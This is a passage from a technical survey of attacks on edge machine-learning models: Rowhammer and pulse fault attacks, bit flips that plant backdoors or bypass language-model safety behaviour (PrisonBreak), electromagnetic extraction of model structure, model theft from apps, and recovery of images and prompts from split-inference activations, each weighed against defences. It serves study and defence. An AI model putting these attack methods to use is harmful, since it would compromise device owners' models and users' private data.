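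Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared the formats using real faults. They copied four image classifiers into a memory chip, 4 megabytes at a time, hit the chip with one pulse, and ran the damaged models on a separate computer. A pulse corrupted about 6 to 8% of the bits, whatever the format. The accuracy of almost all the floating-point models fell to chance. In the 32-bit ones, about 1.3% of the weights became "not a number", an error value that spreads through every later calculation.

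The 8-bit models often did better, depending on where the damage occurred. VGG-11 kept its full 68% accuracy when the pulse hit a middle segment, but dropped to 0.15% when it hit the first segment, which contains the small early layers that all the others depend on.

Quantization protects a model much less against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip than against random faults. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped single random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18. The median loss of accuracy was zero for flips in the 8-bit weights and 75 percentage points for flips in the numbers that quantization had left at high precision. Random faults seldom hit those numbers, because the 8-bit weights make up 90.3 to 99.8% of the parameter bits in the six image and speech networks the team tested.

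The smallest network, a speech-command recogniser with 22,600 parameters, has the lowest of those shares. Up to 64 random bit flips reduced its accuracy to chance in a third of runs, while most of the other models barely changed. Quantization may therefore protect very small models the least.

Even flips confined to 8-bit weights occasionally wreck a model. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on the language model OPT-125M, each flipping about three in every 10,000 weight bits. Most did little harm, but 26 wrecked the model, and in some of those a single flipped bit was enough. So the claim by Li and colleagues is wrong as a general comparison with floating-point models, but developers still can't treat quantization as a defence.

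### Finding the bits that matter

The search method from 2019 starts with the same weight gradients that training uses. For each bit of a quantized weight, it calculates

bit gradient = weight gradient × step size × value of the bit

where the value of the bit is −128, 64, 32 and so on. In each layer, the search picks the bit with the largest gradient (ignoring its sign), flips it if that would increase the errors, measures the damage on a small batch of images, and flips it back. After trying every layer, it keeps the most damaging flip and starts again. Rakin and colleagues needed 13 flips among 93 million bits to cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The attack was a simulation, and it assumed that the attacker knew all the weights.

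Later searches found equally sensitive bits in quantized language models. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that the GenBFA attack cut the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. *SilentStriker* (2025) needed 50 flips to push an 8-bit QwQ-32B below 10% accuracy, but the text stayed fluent, so a user might not notice the fault. *TFL* (2026) reports that another attack, PrisonBreak, bypassed the safety behaviour of language models with fewer than 25 flips. In *SBFA* (2025), a single flip typically did the most damage when the attacker could also reach the 16-bit floating-point numbers left in a quantized model.

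Flipping a bit can also plant a backdoor. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) did this with one bit in full-precision image classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to quantized classifiers, where the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time on average with no average loss of accuracy. Even hourly accuracy tests would therefore miss the change.

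Knowing which bit to flip is only half the attack, because most DRAM cells never flip, and the weak ones differ from device to device, as *ROBBIN* (2026) points out. Suppose one cell in 100 million is weak and the attacker has tested a gibibyte of memory, which is 262,144 pages. The chance that some page has a weak cell in the position of one chosen bit is about

262,144 × 0.00000001 = 0.26%

The chance that 28 chosen bits can all be flipped in the actual memory is practically zero, so *DeepHammer* (2020) searched only among bits that could be flipped there.

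### Attacks on real DRAM

Abumandour and colleagues avoided the search with an attack called CoarseHammer. It works with a flip anywhere in the high-precision numbers, so it requires only the network's architecture, not its weights or any test data. They calculated at least a 94.8% chance of getting one useful flip in memory as robust as in the example above.

They also ran the attack on a server with ordinary DDR4 memory, which had about 37 weak bits per million. The attacking program first finds weak pages in its own memory. It releases them just as the other program loads its model, so that the operating system reuses them for the model's biases. It then hammers the neighbouring rows. The whole attack took 24 to 32 seconds and brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. One of the ten, ResNet8, has the same size and task as the MLPerf Tiny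 classifier.

GPUHammer attacked floating-point models on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found eight memory bits that they could flip. They tried four of these bits against each model, moving the model in memory up to 50 times so that the bit lined up with different weights. Two of the four flips changed a weight's top exponent bit, and the most damaging attempt cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to below 0.1%. The other two changed a weight's fraction and had almost no effect on accuracy. The experiment ran with error correction off, and the same methods produced no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

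| Attack | Where the flips took place | Model | Flips | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | Simulation | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 | 69.8% to 0.1% |
| GPUHammer | A6000 graphics card | ResNet-50, 16-bit floating point | 1 | 80.26% to below 0.1% |
| CoarseHammer | Server with DDR4 | ResNet8, 8-bit | 3 on average | 78.0% to 11.1% |
| CoarseHammer | Server with DDR4 | Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | About 130 on average | 62.2% to 25.0% |

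None of these machines was a phone or an accelerator board, but both use DRAM, and researchers had already used Rowhammer to take over phones. The attacker also needs to run a program on the device, which is much easier on a phone with apps from dozens of companies than on a doorbell camera that runs only its maker's firmware.

### Accelerators and microcontrollers

The pulse experiment on Intel's accelerator needed close physical access but no program on the device. Kučerák and colleagues removed the casing and held a coil a quarter of a millimetre above the chip. Finding a sensitive spot took a long search. When they fired pulses at 2,750 random positions with the chip idle, accuracy collapsed only three times. At the best spot they found, pulses during operation cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.1% to between 2 and 3% in 31% of trials and made the device hang or fail in another 19%.

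The researchers couldn't tell whether the pulses had changed the weights, the compiled instructions or the chip's settings. They tested one accelerator and ran no control series without pulses, although results at a fixed setting were nearly identical on two test days.

Rowhammer attacks DRAM, so it does not apply to a microcontroller that keeps its weights in flash and its intermediate results in on-chip SRAM, but other faults do. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which lasers altered weights on their way from flash to the processor of a 32-bit microcontroller, leaving the file in flash unchanged. In another experiment it lists, a clock glitch made a microcontroller skip part of its last calculation and put every input in the same class.

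Hommes and colleagues combined a fault with a backdoor. They trained image classifiers to give the attacker's label whenever a particular error appeared in the activations, then produced that error on an Arm Cortex-M4 with a pulse or a voltage glitch. The image contains no trigger, and the weights in memory are the ones the developer signed. The attack is hard to carry out because the same attacker must tamper with the model before deployment and later get close to the device.

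### Defences and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data. On Nvidia's workstation cards, it probably uses one extra byte for every 16, enough to correct one flipped bit in the block and detect two. Switching it on would have stopped GPUHammer, but it reduces available memory by about 6.5% and speed in machine-learning tests by 3 to 10%.

Error correction also stopped the next three attacks on graphics cards. But in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the target's neighbours harder than the decoys and, with correction off, got up to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, including two or three in some blocks. With correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour and had to restart. Three flips in one block can cause error correction to repair the data wrongly. After detecting two, the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds,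 long enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data and gain control of the system. Error correction still makes attacks much harder, but a developer cannot add the hardware for it to a finished chip.

Software can recheck the weights while the model runs. One such method, RADAR, stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. Breier and colleagues report that on ResNet-18 it detects 96.1% of attacks and adds about 1% to computation and 5.6 kilobytes to memory use. In proportion to its size, the small MLPerf classifier would need only about 40 bytes.

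However, RADAR protects the top bits of 8-bit weights, the usual targets of a gradient search. Abumandour and colleagues note that CoarseHammer doesn't need those bits, though they did not test it against RADAR. A checksum of the whole 96 KB file would include the biases, but the processor would have to read the entire file for each check. A device on a small battery might do that only occasionally, and any answers since the last check could be wrong. A checksum of the model also misses flips in the program that runs it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such flips in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* to evade all the defences known at the time.

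Intel's accelerator has no documented way to read the loaded weights back, so Kučerák and colleagues suggest periodically classifying a known image and reloading the model if the answer changes. A single image would miss roughly a quarter of the faults that cause the milder type of collapse, because the damaged model still agreed with the healthy one on about 23% of images. Three images would miss about 1% if the errors are independent, but a backdoor would still pass the test.

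Redundant computation can catch smaller errors. Comparing the outputs of two accelerators can reveal a disagreement, and adding a third allows a majority vote, but the extra chips are too expensive for most cheap products. A microcontroller can instead run each image twice, which takes twice the time and energy. That would catch a brief glitch that affected only one run, but if a weight in memory has changed, both runs will use the same wrong value and their outputs will agree.

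## Reading a model from an accelerator's emissions: TPUXtract

An attacker who wants to copy a model rather than change it often needs no special equipment. An Android app is a compressed archive, and many developers store the model in it as an ordinary file, so anyone who downloads the app can unpack it and take the model.

### Copying models out of apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 apps that ran models on the phone, of which 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. It identified encryption by measuring how random each file's bytes looked on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones scored almost exactly 8.

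Encrypting the file often didn't help, because the app has to decrypt a model before running it. The researchers installed apps on their own phones and used a standard analysis tool to copy large blocks of memory just before the app released them. They recovered models from 18 of the 29 apps whose machine-learning features they could trigger. Many app developers buy their models from the same suppliers, so the thefts affected 347 apps. One loan app encrypted each model and then encrypted the archive that held them, but the researchers still found the unencrypted models in memory. The 29 apps were not a random sample, since the researchers favoured widely used models and couldn't get many apps to run the relevant feature.

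*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 403 Google Play apps that used TensorFlow Lite and found 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. The 2020 method recovered just a third of the encrypted models. Some apps used decryption functions that it didn't recognise, and some extracted models lacked the description of their inputs and outputs. *THEMIS* therefore also recorded the app's function calls while the model ran and used the data passed through them to fill in the missing descriptions. This moderate improvement raised the success rate to 90.48%, or 19 of the 21 models.

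### Recording a chip at work

Copying a model from memory requires software access to the device. If the device blocks that access, its holder may still learn about the model through a side channel, which is information leaked by the hardware's physical behaviour, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. When a chip computes, its switching transistors change the current, which changes the magnetic field around the chip. The changing field produces a voltage in a coil held above the chip, and an oscilloscope records that voltage as a trace. The coil only picks up a signal here, unlike in the pulse attacks on Intel's accelerator, which used a coil to disturb the chip.

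*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) applied this technique to the Edge TPU, a Google accelerator chip. *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Seshadri, 2021) reports that Google has used such chips in its Coral boards and the Pixel 4 phone. Google has not published the chip's internal design.

The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board and moved a probe across the chip in a 10-by-10 grid. They found a strong signal at 500 megahertz, which they took to be the chip's clock speed, and fixed the probe where that signal was strongest. The trace from that spot showed the network's layers in the order the chip computed them.

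They wanted to find each layer's settings, known as hyperparameters. For a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, these include the number of filters, their size and how far they move at each step. The main search covered four types of layer:

| Layer type | Choices considered | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts × 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 step lengths × 2 padding rules | 432 |
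| Depthwise convolution | 6 filter sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 step lengths × 2 padding rules | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 window sizes × 2 types × 2 step lengths × 2 padding rules | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 sizes × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| All types | | 5,528 |

### Why the attack works layer by layer

A layer's trace depends on its own settings and on the size of its input, which the earlier layers determine. The same pooling layer produces very different traces after a convolution with 8 filters and after one with 32. An attacker therefore can't record every possible layer once and reuse the recordings for any network. Recording every possible network is also impossible, because there are too many. With 5,528 options for each layer, two layers allow about 30.6 million combinations, and the number for MobileNet V1's 28 layers has 105 digits.

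TPUXtract avoids this by recording its comparison traces, called templates, during the attack. The attacker first runs the unknown model on random inputs and records its trace. The attacker then records a template for each possible first layer on the same board and compares it with the unknown model's trace. The best match reveals the first layer. Every template for the second layer begins with the first layer just found, so the second layer receives an input of the right size and only its settings vary. With this method, two layers take 11,056 templates, and 28 layers take about 155,000.

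The comparison uses Pearson's correlation coefficient, where v stands for the samples in a stretch of the unknown trace and t for the samples in the template:

r = Σ(v − mean of v)(t − mean of t) / √(Σ(v − mean of v)² × Σ(t − mean of t)²)

The value of r is 1 if the two curves have the same shape and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The program slides each template along the trace one sample at a time, so the highest r gives both the layer's settings and its starting point. The program stops when fewer than about 5,000 samples remain, because a layer typically takes 6,000 to 10,000.

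Each layer takes about three hours, nearly all of it spent recording templates. At that rate, the 75 layers of ResNet-50 would take more than nine days. The list of options above includes only filter counts that are powers of two, so it would need to be longer for some networks, such as the standard Inception V3, which also has layers with 80 and 192 filters.

### What the 99.91% measures

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 public models that Google offers for the Edge TPU. They reported 100% accuracy for MobileNet V3 and Inception V3 and 99.4% for ResNet-50. The average over all 18 models was 99.91%, and 14 had no errors.

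These percentages are the share of layer settings that the attack recovered correctly. MobileNet V2 has 308 settings, and the attack got one wrong: it reported 963 outputs for a layer that has 965. The percentages don't include weights, because the attack doesn't recover any. Much of the press coverage gave the impression that the attack copies a working model. A network rebuilt from these results would have the right structure, but the attacker would still have to train it.

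The score also leaves out part of the structure. Seventeen of the 18 models have connections that skip layers or run in parallel and later meet. The trace shows where two branches meet, but not always where both came from. The researchers could trace branches whose values the network adds together, but only by setting weights in the victim's model to zero, and they left open how an attacker would do that. The method failed for branches that the network concatenates. In the tests, they assumed the attacker would guess all these connections correctly. This assumption is plausible for a variant of a well-known network but less so for an unusual design.

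### Why weights are harder to recover

The usual method for recovering weights comes from attacks on encryption. The attacker guesses a weight, calculates the result it would produce for many known inputs, and predicts how many bits would change inside the chip each time. The guess whose predictions best match the measured power use is probably right.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated this attack on complete, trained networks. They first gave the attacker noise-free measurements. For the networks, the table shows how many traces the attacker needed to build a copy as accurate as the original, even if some weights were wrong.

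| Target | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier, 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

Rounding is one reason for the difference. In 16-bit floating point, the numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8, adding either 0.002 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so the attacker can't tell which product the chip added. Inputs to deeper layers also vary less, which gives the attacker fewer useful comparisons.

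Qaiss and colleagues then added noise at a level they estimated from a real attack on an Nvidia board. With 12.24 million traces, the attacker recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of an image classifier, but only 1.7% in the second. Other recent work still targets individual weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026), for example, presents an attack that recovers a single 32-bit weight.

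These results do not show that weights on an Edge TPU are safe. The chip uses 8-bit integers, so each weight has at most 256 possible values and small products aren't rounded to zero. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer models may be easier to attack, but did not test this.

### Who could carry out the attack

TPUXtract needs days of physical access to the device, a probe, an oscilloscope and equipment that aligns the recordings. A rival manufacturer could meet these conditions by buying the product and hiring a hardware-testing laboratory, and a state agency or university group could meet them too. A thief or technician who has the device for only an hour could not recover even one layer.

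Equipment costs vary a lot. Kurian and colleagues used a professional probe station, but Treff, Tiemann and colleagues recovered the structure of models on Intel's accelerator stick with an oscilloscope that cost less than $500 (*Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*). They measured the stick's power use through a resistor in a USB extension cable. They did not recover weights, and they got less complete information about layer settings than Kurian and colleagues did.

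The attacker's hardest task is to run thousands of chosen models on the same setup as the victim's model. The Coral Dev Board allows this because Google sells it to developers. The researchers installed an operating system on it and programmed one of its pins to signal the start of each run. A finished camera that accepts only signed software would reject the attacker's models. The attacker could record templates on a development board with the same chip, but these experiments do not show whether templates from one board would match another board's emissions.

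If a board lets anyone log in and run models, an attacker may be able to copy the model file directly. TPUXtract is therefore most useful against products that protect their own model but still run models supplied by other people. Such products are probably a small share of edge devices.

### Recovering images and words

Emissions can also reveal what the device is processing. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed input images from the electromagnetic emissions of the same Google chip, for several network architectures. The attacker first records the chip's emissions while it processes known images, then trains a generative neural network to turn such recordings back into images. The emissions are therefore a privacy risk for people in front of a camera, even if the model is public. Split inference creates a related risk, but this attack works even if the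 device sends nothing.

*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) describes ScaAR, an attack that predicts private attributes of a user's input from the traces without first recovering the whole input.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues extended this kind of attack to language models in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026). They ran Llama-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, and held a probe under the processor. They recorded 120,750 traces, each while the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". A classifier trained on most of these traces identified the word in the rest with 97.2% accuracy.

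They also tried to recover words outside the list. Just before choosing each word or word fragment, the model computes a vector h of 2,048 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every entry in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

W is public for this model, so an attacker who can estimate h from the trace can calculate the scores. For words missing from the training traces, the correct entry ranked in the top 100 of 128,256 in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54. That narrows down the topic but usually doesn't identify the word. The main experiment was easier than real eavesdropping, because every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and then the keyword, and the processor ran at a fixed clock speed.

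### What a stolen model enables

A thief with a complete copy of a model avoids paying to license or develop one. Sun and colleagues reported that a face-recognition supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline. They estimated that developing a comparable model would cost about $772,000. Of that, $725,000 was a year's pay for five engineers, so the estimate depends heavily on team size.

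A copy also makes adversarial inputs easier to prepare. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the answer and try as many versions as necessary on another computer, so the owner of the original sees no suspicious queries. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that the camera is filming a live person instead of a photograph. One such model appeared in 81 apps, so an image that fools one copy might fool them all. More than 100 of the apps they found used on-device models for banking or loans.

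The architecture without the weights is less useful to an attacker, but it still helps. Huckelberry and colleagues attacked the small MLPerf classifier by training a substitute network, and an attacker who knows the real layer settings can give the substitute the same structure. CoarseHammer, the memory-fault attack by Abumandour and colleagues, needs the architecture but not the weights. Recovering the weights of a few layers helps further. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had extracted and retrained the rest. This took less training data than starting from scratch, and adversarial images made with the resulting model fooled the original more often.

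### Protections and their costs

Encrypting the stored model file (encryption at rest) is worth doing because it stops people from simply unpacking an app and taking the model, but it doesn't protect the decrypted copy in memory. Sun and colleagues captured most of their models from memory that apps had released without erasing. Erasing that memory before releasing it would have blocked their simplest method, but not their others. A trusted execution environment can hide the decrypted model from other software, but Sun and colleagues point out that it can't easily use the phone's graphics processor, on which 54% of the apps relied.

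Obfuscation, such as removing layer names or converting the model to program code, makes a model harder to understand, but a thief can still run it. One malware detector had a readable model but encrypted the list of the model's input features, and researchers recovered that list from the running app.

Watermarking can help an owner prove that a model was stolen, but it doesn't prevent the theft. Huang and colleagues built a tool that an app store could use to watermark a finished model without retraining it. The watermark is a backdoor that makes the model give a chosen wrong label to images with a secret patch. A suspect model that responds to the patch the same way is probably a copy. The tool worked on 327 of the 403 apps. Its drawbacks depend on how much suitable data the app store has. The ranges below cover three network types and four image datasets.

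| Data available to the app store | Patched images that get the chosen label | Loss of accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–90% | 3.5–12.8 points |
| Scarce | 87–95% | 1.9–6.7 points |
| Plentiful | 93–99% | 0.1–0.9 points |

A loss of up to 12.8 points is too much for most products. The watermark is also a risk, because anyone who learns the patch can trigger the wrong label. In Huang and colleagues' example of a skin-cancer app, the patch changed "melanoma" to a benign diagnosis. The watermark survived three attacks that train a copy from the model's outputs. Huang and colleagues did not test whether further training would remove it, arguing that the deployed format doesn't allow training. However, a thief could rebuild the network in a format that does.

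None of these measures reduces emissions. *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (Dubey and Aysu, 2025) proposes a defence for Edge TPUs already in use. The developer trains several interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device picks one at random for every run. With two versions of each of two layers, there are four possible networks, so an attacker who combines traces from many runs mixes measurements of different weights.

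The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between two values, so Dubey and Aysu built one from ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

result = ReLU(r) × x + ReLU(−r) × y

If the random number r is 1, the result is x. If r is −1, the result is y.

The researchers measured leakage with a t-score, which compares the average trace for one fixed input with the average for random inputs. A score above 4.5 indicates detectable leakage. Randomly choosing a version of each layer halved the score in a small digit classifier, but left it above 4.5. Since the score grows roughly with the square root of the number of traces, halving it means an attacker needs about four times as many. The random choice reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in three small networks. In a 2026 revision, they brought some later layers close to or below 4.5 by making the versions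 more different. Training time, model size and delay grow in proportion to the number of versions.

This defence does not address either attack demonstrated on the Edge TPU. TPUXtract could still recover the layer settings because every version has the same architecture, and Dubey and Aysu acknowledge that their method doesn't protect inputs. Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations at random points, changing the order of layers between runs or running other work at the same time, but they did not measure the overhead of these changes. Makers of existing products would struggle to rearrange the chip's instructions because Google's proprietary compiler doesn't let them access the instructions it generates.

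## Sending part of the computation to the cloud: split inference

In split inference, the device runs part of the model and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the rest. The server therefore receives information that an eavesdropper would need a probe to get from an Edge TPU. Developers use split inference when a model is too large or too slow for the device, or when the model's owner doesn't want to distribute all of it. They often present it as a privacy measure too, because the original image or text stays on the device.

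The device runs the first layers, f1, on its input x and sends the activations h:

h = f1(x)

The server runs the remaining layers, f2, and returns the answer y:

y = f2(h)

The server therefore has the answer as well as the activations, unless the device also runs the last layers. If the answer is a diagnosis, the server has private information even if it can't recover the image.

### Where to split the network

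The usual aim is to minimize the total delay:

delay = device time + (size of h ÷ upload speed) + network delay + server time

*Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) automated the choice of where to split a model by estimating how much time and energy each layer would take. In an invented example, a camera needs 200 milliseconds to run an image classifier and a server needs 10. The network delay is 20 milliseconds, and the connection uploads either 1 or 10 megabytes per second.

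| Choice | Data sent | Device time | Server time | Total at 1 MB/s | Total at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the image | 150 kB | 0 ms | 10 ms | 180 ms | 45 ms |
| Split early | 800 kB | 20 ms | 9 ms | 849 ms | 129 ms |
| Split late | 25 kB | 120 ms | 4 ms | 169 ms | 147 ms |
| Run everything on the device | 0 | 200 ms | 0 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |

The late split is slightly faster than the other options on the slow connection, but sending the image is by far the fastest on the fast one. A device that chooses only for speed would therefore reveal the most when its connection is fast.

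Network delay matters more for language models, which produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. *RAC* (2026), which proposes a way to compress the activations, describes how the model processes the whole prompt at once, then repeats the exchange with the server for every new token.

In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) ran the first two and last two of Mistral 7B's 32 layers on his own graphics card and the rest on a rented one. Each token took 120 milliseconds, including 77 for the network, which gave 8.3 tokens per second. Guessing several tokens ahead raised this to 9.3 at best. His own card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens per second, so splitting a language model only makes sense if it doesn't fit on the local device.

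### Why activations can reveal the input

Suppose a layer turns two pixels into their sum and their difference. If the pixels are 7 and 3, the device sends 10 and 4. Neither number is a pixel, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the pixels by calculating (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 and (10 − 4) / 2 = 3.

Real layers lose some information, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. But they also compute many overlapping combinations of the same pixels, so one channel often preserves what another loses. Ordinary training leads f1 to keep the information f2 uses, and doesn't penalize it for keeping anything else. The activations of a face detector may therefore still contain information about the room behind the face.

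*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts to a language model almost surely produce different activations. An attacker who has f1 can therefore check a guessed prompt by running it through f1 and comparing the output with the observed activations. The number of possible prompts is enormous, but attackers have found much faster methods than trying them all.

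### Two ways to reverse the computation

One family of attacks searches for an input that produces the right activations. The attacker runs a random image through a copy of f1 and measures how far the result is from h. Gradients show how to change each pixel to reduce that distance, and the attacker repeats the process, often thousands of times, to find the image x that minimizes

distance(f1(x), h) + λ × R(x)

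Many images can produce almost the same h, so the term R, weighted by λ, penalizes those that look unnatural. The attacker normally needs the weights of f1, which a server operator often has because it supplied the model or the device uses a public one. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses trial and error instead of gradients, so it can work without the weights.

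The other family trains a network g to turn activations back into images. The attacker runs f1 on a collection of images and adjusts g to minimize the average of

(g(f1(x)) − x)²

Training g doesn't require the weights, only pairs of images and activations. A server operator could buy one of the devices, show it pictures and record the activations it sends. Training takes time, but g can then invert new activations quickly.

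*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) introduced early versions of both methods. It also covered the case where the attacker can't query f1 and has to build a substitute for it. The attacks partly reconstructed images but worked much less well on activations from deeper layers, so a late split seemed to offer some privacy.

### Recovering images from deep layers

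Newer attacks use image generators, which have learned what photographs usually look like. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, an attack that needs no access to the weights. The attacker first trains a network to translate activations into the compressed image code used by the generator Stable Diffusion. Decoding this code directly gives a blurry picture, so a lightly adapted copy of Stable Diffusion corrects the code in a single step before decoding.

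The researchers trained FIA-Flow on 4,096 pairs of images and activations and tested it on 1,000 other images. They measured how often the classifier ResNet-50 labeled the reconstruction correctly, and how often a language model that can read images judged that the reconstruction showed the same main object as the original. The table gives the results when ResNet-50 was also the model being split, after a layer in each of its four stages.

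| Split point in ResNet-50 | Reconstructions classified correctly | Same main object |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| Stage 2 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Stage 3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| Stage 4 | 36.8% | 18.0% |

A device would have to run almost the whole network to get much protection. The language model's lower figure for stage 4 is probably the better guide, because ResNet-50 was both the network under attack and the one used to score the results. With only 128 training pairs, FIA-Flow achieved 27.7% and 12.5% at stage 4. That count slightly understates the data the attack needs, since Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a vast collection of images.

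*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) combines an image generator with the search method and does need the weights of f1. Its generator, a diffusion model, turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. At each step, DRAG estimates the finished picture, runs it through f1 and nudges the process towards pictures whose activations match h.

Lei and colleagues tested the attack on large general-purpose image models, including a version of CLIP with a 12-layer image encoder. On a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical, DRAG scored 0.67 when the split came after the last layer, and the 2019 search method scored 0.39. With the split after layer 3, a simpler method scored slightly higher than DRAG, 0.97 to 0.95, so the generator is mainly useful when the split comes late in the model. The test used only 30 images, 10 from each of three datasets.

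In another experiment, they replaced Stable Diffusion with a model trained only on bedrooms, and the score after the last layer fell from 0.67 to 0.40, which suggests how much the generator contributes. A sharp reconstruction can therefore contain plausible details that were never in the original. This matters to an attacker who wants to identify a face or read a number plate, but one who only wants to know what is in the room may not need exact details.

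In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) obtained more faithful reconstructions by using the activations throughout the generation process rather than only at the start. Across five networks, CLIP classified 79 to 81% of the recovered images the same way as the originals. They present the method partly as a service, since an operator could check an alarm by looking at the recovered picture. A camera maker that offered this service could not credibly claim that the server has no access to the picture.

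### Shuffled and missing image patches

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and turn each into a token, a list of numbers describing it. A typical picture gives 196 tokens. A device can drop some tokens to save bandwidth, or shuffle them so the server receives them in random order. Shuffling adds almost no overhead, and some models can still classify the picture afterwards.

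Shuffling the tokens also offers some privacy, but an attacker can use traces of their original positions to put them back in order. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) reports that shuffling cut the similarity score of an ordinary inverse network from 0.70 to 0.25. The traces remain because a vision transformer adds information about each square's position before its first layer. The paper's attack, SARA, trains a network to estimate where each token belongs, reorders the tokens, fills any gaps with another network, and then reconstructs the image.

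SARA largely undid the shuffling, even at deep split points. An earlier test by Lei and colleagues was more favourable to the defence. Their position finder placed only 21.4% of tokens correctly after CLIP's last layer, although it was off by little more than two squares on average. It examined each token separately, whereas SARA's best position finder considers all the tokens together. SARA's networks were also trained on about 320,000 images, far more than FIA-Flow used.

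Dropping tokens gave better protection because it removes information instead of rearranging it, but it also reduced accuracy. It worked best when a standard vision transformer was split at a late layer. With a model originally trained to fill in missing parts of images, SARA's similarity score stayed above 0.5 at every depth.

### Recovering prompts from language models

Text is in some ways easier to recover than images, because each token must come from a known vocabulary. In Fan and Wang's ActInv attack, the server knows the model's weights. It starts with a random list of numbers for each token in the prompt and adjusts all the lists together until they produce the activations the device sent. It then replaces each list with the closest entry in the vocabulary, so small errors in the numbers often disappear.

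When the device ran the first five blocks of layers, 96 to 100% of the tokens that ActInv returned were correct. The tests covered ten models and two sets of prompts, one of which consisted of patients' questions to doctors. Attacking an 8-billion-parameter model took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, an operator could not read every prompt on a busy service but could target particular customers.

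Moving the split deeper into the model doesn't reliably keep prompts private. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. They also trained an inversion model for attackers who don't know the weights, which scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

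Cunningham found lower recovery rates when the server lacked the weights of the device's layers. His attack identified 59% of tokens with the first two layers on the device and 35% with the first eight. He trained the attack on only about 880 examples, and it ignored the surrounding words, so he describes these figures as a lower bound on the risk. The test set was small, and results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. For a public model such as Mistral 7B, the server can download the missing weights unless the user has altered them.

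The answer needs protection too. Cunningham kept the last two layers on his own machine, so the server never produced readable text. But the activations it returned were only two layers away from the answer, and an attacker could try to decode them the same way as the prompt.

### Defences and their costs

Encryption in transit, such as TLS, stops people on the network from reading the activations and adds little delay on a phone. It does not protect the activations from the server, which has to decrypt them before using them.

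Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it can't read. It would solve the privacy problem, but Cunningham estimates that it makes inference 100 to 1,000 times slower. Most proposals for edge devices therefore alter the activations, in the hope that the change will hinder f2 less than it hinders an attacker. The table shows attacks on three networks.

| Change to the activations | Network | Attack result without the change | With the change | Effect on the network's own task |
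|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, variance 0.1 | Qwen3-0.6B | 99.8% of returned tokens correct | 94.5% | Sensible answer in the published example |
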